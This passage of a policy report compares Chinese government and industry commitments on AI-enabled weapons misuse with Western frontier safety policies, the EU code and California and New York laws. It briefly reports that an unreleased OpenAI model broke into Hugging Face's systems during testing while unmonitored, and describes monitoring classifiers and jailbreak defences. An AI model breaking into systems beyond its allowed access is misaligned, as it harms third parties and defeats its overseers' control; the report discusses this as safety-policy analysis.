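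The published text supports the commenter on the main point. The "we" in the July commitments refers to the members of CnAISDA, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. The text comes with no list of companies. CAICT's announcement mentions "signatory companies" (签署企业), but the phrase most likely refers to those that had signed in 2024. In January 2026, CAICT still counted 22 signatories to the original commitments and described the July text separately.

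The commenter was less accurate in calling the text a work plan. It has no tasks or deadlines, and in the preamble the members adopt it as their "code of conduct". There is no public evidence on whether CAICT asked DeepSeek to endorse it, so DeepSeek may have refused privately.

The institutions that launched the July text, which contains the promise about high-risk scenarios, mostly do research or advise on policy. If no company signed that text, the companies that release China's most widely used models have publicly accepted only the 2024 version, which does not include the promise.

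### What companies have disclosed

CAICT asked signatories of the original commitments to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk. Concordia AI reports that CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which cover weapons.

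In July 2025, 18 of the 22 signatories disclosed their work through a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. CAICT counted 43 practices, covering the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and could learn little from them about individual companies. To judge a company's work on weapons misuse, a reader would need to know not just that it has a red team, but which agents or pathogens the testers asked about, how hard they tried to get past the safeguards, and what result would have delayed the launch.

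CAICT's own report from January 2026 includes some more specific examples of company practice:

- China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure and services.
- Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities.
- iFlytek audited the code of its training platform and tested whether attackers could break into it.
- Alibaba set compliance points for personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property.

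These measures are useful and show that at least some signatories have done concrete work, but they address ordinary cybersecurity and legal compliance. When CAICT discussed frontier risks in the same report, it used OpenAI as its example of a company that had set limits for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAICT would presumably have preferred a Chinese example if a signatory had offered a good one.

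### Who checks the disclosures

No independent body verifies what the companies report. When CAICT announced the July 2025 text, it promised to work with signatories through disclosure and testing. Six months later, it still described testing the truth of disclosures as something the industry could do in future. The commitments have no complaints procedure and no rule for removing a company that breaks them.

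CAICT tests models, but the tests are voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. According to ChinAI, companies could register for the 2026 assessments, which CAICT planned to run in June and July before issuing certificates and publishing results. Most of the earlier results CAICT had reported were anonymous, so the public often cannot tell which companies did badly.

The published tests also cover other subjects. In 2025, CAICT assessed 15 coding models from three signatories, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, to see whether they wrote faulty code or helped with cyberattacks. Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the long safety report that CAICT released that November, and called this surprising after Yu's warning in July. CAICT acknowledged in the report that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic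 laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

CAICT mentioned weapons briefly in its January 2026 report, writing that companies using AI find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. That is a fair point, but companies can start testing without an exact probability. They can measure what a model can do and decide in advance which abilities they would consider too dangerous to release.

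### Weapons tests and safety policies by late 2026

The best evidence on whether signatories have gone further covers only three of them. The Future of Life Institute reviewed Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that none had published a safety framework. All three received an F for risk assessment, a category that includes tests for dangerous capabilities and trials of how much a model helps people. Only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. A company with a low grade may still run weapons tests privately, but outsiders cannot use private tests to judge its models.

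Z.ai's record is somewhat confusing because in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute had listed it as having published a safety framework and begun to implement it. The 2026 finding is probably more reliable because it comes from a fuller review, in which the institute recommended that Z.ai publish a "full" framework. The company may have released a shorter document that the institute first counted and later judged inadequate. In either case, Z.ai still had not delivered the framework it promised in Seoul for February 2025.

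Less is known about the other 19 signatories, which include Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. CAICT looked across the industry for examples of good practice and cited no weapons test or frontier safety policy from any of them. This is only indirect evidence that they have none, and it dates from January 2026.

Some companies have become more cautious about individual models since then. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI ran headlines about a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and new limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has access. But taking such steps for one model does not commit a company to taking them for the next, whereas a published policy with thresholds would.

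## What the Chinese government says about weapons misuse in diplomacy and security policy

Chinese diplomats have warned since 2023 that terrorists and criminals could misuse AI. They rarely connect this risk with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although the standards committee TC260 has done so in its framework since 2024. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry about AI and biological weapons in September 2026, the spokesman did not mention biological weapons in his reply. Scholars at Tsinghua University have been much more specific. The government has drafted export controls that could give officials a say over models whose weights a company plans to publish.

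### Policy documents from 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding statement of China's position to other governments, in October 2023. One clause calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, quotes it in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The clause does not mention weapons, and its term for misuse (恶用滥用) could also cover online fraud and extremist propaganda.

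The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, is more practical. It proposes that countries test AI systems for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Sharing information could help against weapons misuse. For example, a developer that noticed someone trying to get instructions for growing a pathogen could warn developers in other countries before that person tried their models. But the plan is also voluntary, does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and sets up no channel for such warnings. Li reports that Chinese industry has begun work on standards for sharing threat information, but his examples (data poisoning, model theft and adversarial attacks) are all attacks on AI systems themselves.

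In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. It discusses AI mainly as a military technology and states China's position that humans must keep control of weapons systems. It discusses weapons of mass destruction mainly in terms of treaties and export controls. The paper sets out policy and places no duties on AI companies.

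China does have binding duties in this field, however. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution counts missiles as means of delivery, so it covers almost the same weapons that TC260 lists. States must also control "related materials", which include technology on their own national control lists that could be used to make these weapons. The resolution does not mention AI, but if China put a dangerous kind of model on its control list, there would be a reasonable argument that the resolution already covered it.

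### September 2026

On 5 August 2026, China's chargé d'affaires, Sun Lei, told the Security Council that terrorist groups increasingly used AI, drones and the internet for incitement, recruitment, financing and attacks, according to Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026). He returned to the subject on 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, and asked countries to refine their rules for emerging technologies, according to Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026). Neither report mentions weapons of mass destruction.

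Sun named the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, in both speeches. The United States removed that group from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, so governments that agree to keep AI away from terrorists may still disagree about which groups are terrorist.

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an article for a magazine published by the CAC, he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He wanted a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (16 September 2026) summarises the article.

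Chen was concerned about political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign espionage, data leaks and AI in warfare. He argued that AI reduces the skill and cost needed for sophisticated cyberattacks, and TC260 made a similar argument about weapons in 2024. China Daily does not report that he extended this argument to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. His article imposes no duties, though a minister with his powers can push for the reviews and laws he wants. A monitoring platform could also look for weapons misuse if the officials running it chose to.

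On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to an essay on AI safety by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) quotes Guo's warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global governance. TC260 released the third edition of its framework on the same day.

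The next day, a reporter asked Guo to expand on his response to American technology leaders who wanted to slow frontier AI, and asked how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026) reports his reply that China took AI risks of all kinds very seriously and was improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to prevent misuse. He pointed to the new edition of the framework and added that a few countries or companies acting alone could hardly find an effective solution.

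Guo did not mention biological weapons. He may have meant his reference to the framework as an answer, since its earlier editions cover them, and spokesmen tend to avoid technical detail. But he did not say how likely the government considers the risk, which agency is responsible for it, or what a developer would have to do about it.

At a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for resolute action against terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups that misuse AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He asked governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

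Fu called for caution on military AI and said humans must always make the final decision. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. These remarks concern weapons that use AI. Xinhua does not report him discussing the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons.

His statement is not binding. The Council can pass binding resolutions, as it did in 2004, but the published accounts give no sign that China proposed one. Other governments were not much more specific, at least according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). France wanted common rules and stronger safeguards, and Britain wanted AI companies to be more transparent. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

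### The Xi-Trump meetings

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Chinese and American officials had already discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those discussions candid and constructive.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI from the visit: a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two presidents also agreed that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The list does not mention the use of AI to make weapons.

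The White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the name does not necessarily mean that Washington wanted to discuss only systems far beyond today's. Apart from the name, the Chinese and American descriptions of the forum match closely.

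The incident channel may be the more useful result for weapons misuse. If a Chinese company found that someone in the United States had used its model to plan an attack with a pathogen, Chinese officials could use the channel to warn their American counterparts directly. But the published text does not define "incident", so each government can decide whether the term covers a suspicious user or only an attack that has already happened.

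Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those methods could include tests for biological or chemical abilities, though Bessent did not say so. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi and President Biden reached a similar understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

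### Terrorists, the UN and technological monopoly

Chinese diplomats usually argue that the danger comes from non-state actors, that the UN should lead the response, and that nobody should use safety as an excuse to keep technology from others. Fu repeated all three points at another Security Council debate on 24 November, which Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) covers.

| Statement | Who might misuse AI | Where to make rules | Objection to monopoly or exclusion |
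|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | UN framework | Opposes technological monopolies |
| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | Hostile forces, foreign intelligence agencies, some states and organisations | A "fair and open" international system | Opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" |
| Guo Jiakun, 15 September 2026 | Nobody in particular | UN | A few countries or companies cannot solve the problem alone |
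| Fu Cong, 23 September 2026 | Terrorists, extremists, transnational criminals | UN | Opposes exclusive "small circles" |
| Fu Cong, 24 November 2026 | Terrorists and extremists | UN | Opposes technological barriers and stretching the idea of national security |

Chen's article is the exception to the emphasis on non-state actors. He wrote about the dangers his ministry exists to counter, many of which come from foreign governments. Chinese diplomacy therefore emphasizes non-state actors more than Chinese security policy as a whole does.

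Non-state actors are a concern. Hangzhou Net's *高度警惕AI武器化风险* (2026), a column by a professor at Hangzhou City University, relays press reports that Anthropic had found a small team in an unstable part of the Middle East using its Claude models to develop guided rockets, long-range ballistic missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles. One AI agent wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The professor cautioned that the reports still needed confirmation. He thought that AI was reducing the cost of expert knowledge, which had been one of the greatest costs of making advanced weapons.

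Western critics can still argue that Beijing's position lets it discuss AI risks without accepting limits on its own behaviour. A promise to fight terrorists is easy for a government to make, since almost every government already makes it. It does not limit what a Chinese laboratory may build or publish. UN negotiations are slow, and China can veto any Security Council resolution it dislikes. Fu also encouraged open-source development in his September speech, but the published accounts do not show him explaining how to keep the resulting models away from terrorists.

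China replies that rich countries use safety to protect their lead. Chen complained that some states restricted access to advanced technology and equipment in the name of national security. Fu said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The Hangzhou professor wrote that safety must not become a new reason to maintain a technological monopoly, though he also wanted clear international limits on using AI to make weapons. Amodei's essay probably did little to reassure Beijing, because he described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Lim, writing in Singapore's Straits Times, interprets China's aim as an equal say in setting the standards.

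China has sometimes asked for firmer rules than the United States has. It has long supported legally binding verification of compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, while the United States rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001. At the Security Council in September, the American representative offered no limits on frontier AI either.

China's support for the UN is a good answer to who should write the rules, but it does little to settle what the rules should be. While supporting the UN, China could also publish the level of biological ability that would make its own companies' models too dangerous to release, and invite other countries to adopt the same level.

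### How scholars at Tsinghua assess the risk

The CISS essays appeared in March 2026, a month after talks in Munich where the centre discussed misuse by non-state actors with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. CISS does research for the foreign ministry and other departments, so officials have probably heard these arguments. But the six authors do not speak for the government, and they disagree with one another on some points.

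Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, thinks there is broad international agreement that AI-assisted disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks. She describes CBRN misuse as less likely but extremely harmful, and she worries most that a model could let someone without training attempt dangerous experiments sooner.

Xiao's main evidence comes from American research. In tests that OpenAI ran with outside experts in 2023, a model without safeguards helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than ordinary searching did. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, later found that three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from commercially available DNA. She cites no comparable test of a Chinese model.

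Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that a biological design tool becomes highly dangerous only when other weaknesses are present, such as poorly supervised laboratories, materials that are easy to buy across borders, and practical know-how circulating online. On this view, a government could reduce the risk by tightening controls on laboratories and suppliers, even if it could do nothing about the model.

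Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, found that terrorist groups' use of language models was still scattered and experimental. His examples mostly concern propaganda, recruitment and planning. One is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged him. None of Sun's cases involves a completed weapon of mass destruction.

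#### Disagreements with American counterparts

Xiao identifies an unresolved dispute over whether to judge risk by the user's intent or by the wider effects of the technology. A regulator focused on intent tries to identify dangerous people and keep them away from powerful models, while one focused on effects considers what happens once an ability becomes widely available, and may restrict a model before anyone has tried to misuse it. Xiao does not assign these positions to particular countries, but she leans towards judging by effects, arguing that the risk comes from the spread of abilities and does not depend entirely on intent. Her view is in tension with the speeches of Chinese diplomats, who define the danger by naming terrorists and criminals.

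Xiao disagrees more openly with the US and British governments about the move from "AI safety" to "AI security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the Trump administration gave new functions to its centre for AI standards. Xiao translates the new term as 安全化, which means turning something into a security issue. She accepts that governments put national security first, but thinks the change has weakened cooperation by drawing AI into geopolitical rivalry.

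The change may have helped efforts against weapons misuse in particular. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would focus on serious risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and it dropped bias and freedom of speech from the remit. Xiao's criticism is more convincing for international cooperation, because governments are reluctant to share what they classify as security information.

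Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, says the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no results because of differences over technology policy and security, strategic rivalry, and the later change of government in the US. He thinks misuse by non-state actors is easier to discuss than trade or military affairs, because an agreement would restrict the most dangerous uses of AI without limiting either country's development.

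#### What the scholars would do

Several of the authors suggest measures that go well beyond official Chinese statements:

- Xiao would let developers publish models with general reasoning or programming skills, but would restrict the release of any model that had shown CBRN-related abilities. Outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity would help test open-weight models before release.
- Lu Chuanying of Tongji University proposes a binding convention modelled partly on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models.
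- Qi suggests that China and the United States start small, for example by both adopting basic guardrails for models that produce chemical or biological outputs, while their regulators exchange some technical information.
- Sun wants international export controls to cover highly capable models, and cloud companies to check who is renting computing power to train them.

Sun's proposal is surprising because Chinese officials often criticise American technology controls. He agrees that those controls mainly serve to win a technological competition, but thinks they also make it somewhat harder for unidentified users to obtain powerful models. His main example is the American framework for controlling the spread of AI chips and model weights, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025. Qi is more cautious and warns that broad restrictions could hold back poorer countries.

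### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, seven months after Sun made his proposal, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims and said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

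The draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The safety argument for this exemption is that a company that keeps the model on its own servers can still watch for suspicious requests and cut off users. But the exemption also means that the draft offers no protection against a weapons maker abroad who uses a Chinese chatbot. It also suits a government that wants its companies to sell AI services abroad without giving away the underlying technology.

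Technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers is exempt. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

That procedure could matter more for weapons misuse than anything Chinese diplomats said in 2026, because an export licence could give officials a chance to examine open-weight models before release, which the filing rules most likely do not provide. Its effect on the weapons risk would depend on what officials ask for. The aim of preventing misuse is compatible with a form that records only the developer's name and the model's size, which would achieve little, or with a requirement to submit results from biological and chemical tests, which would come close to what Xiao recommended.

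The controls also complicate China's diplomatic position. Three weeks before the ministry published the draft, Fu told the Security Council that countries had the right to choose their own AI technologies, products and services. China can answer that its list is narrow and that it treats open-source models generously, but the US government also describes its own controls as narrow.

The list was still a draft in early December 2026. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

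## How the obligations compare with Western frontier policies

Chinese guidance on weapons misuse does not set a test, and the tests that Chinese developers must pass before launch do not mention weapons. Western developers, by contrast, wrote their own policies, which name the weapons. The European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of this practice into law.

By December 2025, 12 companies, none of them Chinese, had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is an American organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the 12 companies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for stopping a release and eight gave conditions for stopping development. Help with biological weapons was among the threats the policies covered most often.

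### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

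Neither threshold covers nuclear or radiological weapons, so Anthropic's list of weapons is now shorter than the one TC260 published in 2024. METR quotes Anthropic's 2025 version, which covered all four CBRN types.

Anthropic does not commit to particular tests, because it found that fixed tests went out of date. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which gives its evidence on what its models can do and how well the safeguards work, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. METR describes earlier trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that measured how much the model helped novices and how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate.

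A model that crosses the lower threshold must have what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections. Anthropic (2026) explains the original plan for them, which had four layers:

- Anthropic gives most users the standard safeguards and vets partners who need looser ones.
- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous content, read each request and answer in real time and can block them.
- Other models examine exchanges afterwards. A cheap one scans for anything suspicious and passes it to a stronger one.
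- Staff look for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly.

To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder and to require several people to approve access. At the higher threshold, it thinks the whole industry should probably meet level 4 of RAND's five-level security scale, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

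The conditions for holding back a model have changed most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company separated the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons among the measures that Anthropic will keep regardless of what its competitors do.

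Anthropic now promises to delay development or release only if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research, so a model that helped novices make a weapon but could not automate research would not trigger them. Releasing such a model without ASL-3 protections would still break the policy. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

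Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review, or if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Another outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the results.

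### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is rated High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is rated Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

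OpenAI is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. TC260 has given no comparable figure. OpenAI is still researching the threat from nuclear and radiological weapons and has set no threshold for them. If a model showed abilities in these areas, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

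OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses their results to judge a model's chemical ability. This saves effort, but it could miss a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

The tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include questions about laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting and a task on how coronaviruses enter human cells. Several cover help that a beginner would otherwise need from a supervisor.

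OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and it must protect the model against theft during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has determined which safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who may reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

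### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) covers all four CBRN types. A model reaches its critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A lower level, introduced in April 2026, covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google does not set a numerical threshold for either level.

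Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. The testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since a determined user would do the same. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if new abilities could undermine its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

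For a model at the critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before any external release. Google does not require these misuse safeguards for internal use or further development. It relies on background checks and access restrictions to guard against misuse by its own staff.

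Google recommends protecting model weights at "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The measures include identity checks for staff with sensitive access and a round-the-clock incident team. Google can accept less protection if similar models elsewhere are less secure, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A company could therefore release open weights for a model that had crossed the weapons threshold and still comply with this policy.

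### Help compared with what

OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Google's baseline without generative AI make the thresholds stricter than they may first appear. Suppose that one novice in 100 could complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine, five with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and six with a new model. The new model adds five successes per 100 novices compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the open-weight model.

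The older baseline stops a developer from treating each small step as harmless when many of them add up to a large change. But both companies may still use the newer comparison when they decide on safeguards. Google may take into account that another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

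A reasonable argument for these exceptions is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm, and mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists, if anyone can download an equally dangerous model. But the exceptions also let the least careful developer influence the standard for everyone else. An American company could cite a Chinese open-weight release as a reason to relax its own safeguards, so these releases matter even to people who never use them.

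### How the companies have treated their own rules

Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing its April 2025 revision, while others worried about its new allowance for rivals' releases. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

Anthropic justifies its own change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This may be true, but any company competing with others would want to believe it. Anthropic's 2023 policy was valuable largely because it applied regardless of what competitors did.

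The best evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI found it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. It slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level in any category.

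Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks as a precaution and put its largest frontier run on hold. It also required monitoring when training its most capable models, which increased the computing needed by roughly 20%.

A case from the same month showed how a company can follow its policy and still miss a danger, because a threshold helps only if the developer recognises that a model may be near it. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, as its chief scientist admitted, the company had underestimated what it could do.

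Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began rewriting the framework because its models were outgrowing it. A company should probably revise its rules when it learns from an incident. But a company that is free to do this can also revise them when they become inconvenient, and outsiders can't settle which reason explains a given change.

### The European code of practice

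The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show the European Commission that it complies with the duties by other means. The code's status is somewhat like that of GB/T 45654-2025 in China.

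The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, according to the code's text as quoted by METR. Each company decides where to set its tiers.

A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess, or keep the model off the market. It must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model, usually by the time of release.

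The code also covers protection of the model's weights. The developer must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups. It waives these commitments for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

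The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a developer that wrongly judged a model safe could release it before officials had read the report.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

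The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so it is closer to a test of uplift than to a ban on dangerous information.

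A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it sends the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models.

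The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties and a negligible share for the largest developers.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company chooses which promises to include in the framework it files under the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties separately from its Preparedness Framework and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents. California could therefore fine a company for breaking its filed framework, but not necessarily for breaking its better-known voluntary policy.

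METR (2025) also published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code, with some material from SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from CBRN weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law.

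The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Comparison on seven points

The table compares the main rules and pledges. The entry for TC260's framework describes the 2024 and 2025 editions, whose measures on weapons are better documented than those of the 2026 edition.

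| Instrument | Weapons named | Trigger | Required test | Required safeguard | Stop condition | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | No fixed level of ability | None for weapons | None; it recommends filtering data, limiting services and tracing use | None | None required | None |
| Chinese filing rules and GB/T 45654-2025 | None | Public service that could influence opinion | Question banks on 31 risks | Data filtering, blocked keywords, refusals | No launch without approval | Provincial and national regulators | Correction orders, suspension, fines under other laws |
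| AIIA commitments | None | Release or update | Red-teaming on unspecified subjects | "Appropriate" measures for open-source models | None | None | None |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | Significant help to people with basic training | Evaluations chosen by the company | ASL-3 protections | Promised delays only for models that can automate AI research | Yearly check of procedures; expert review in some cases | None in the policy |
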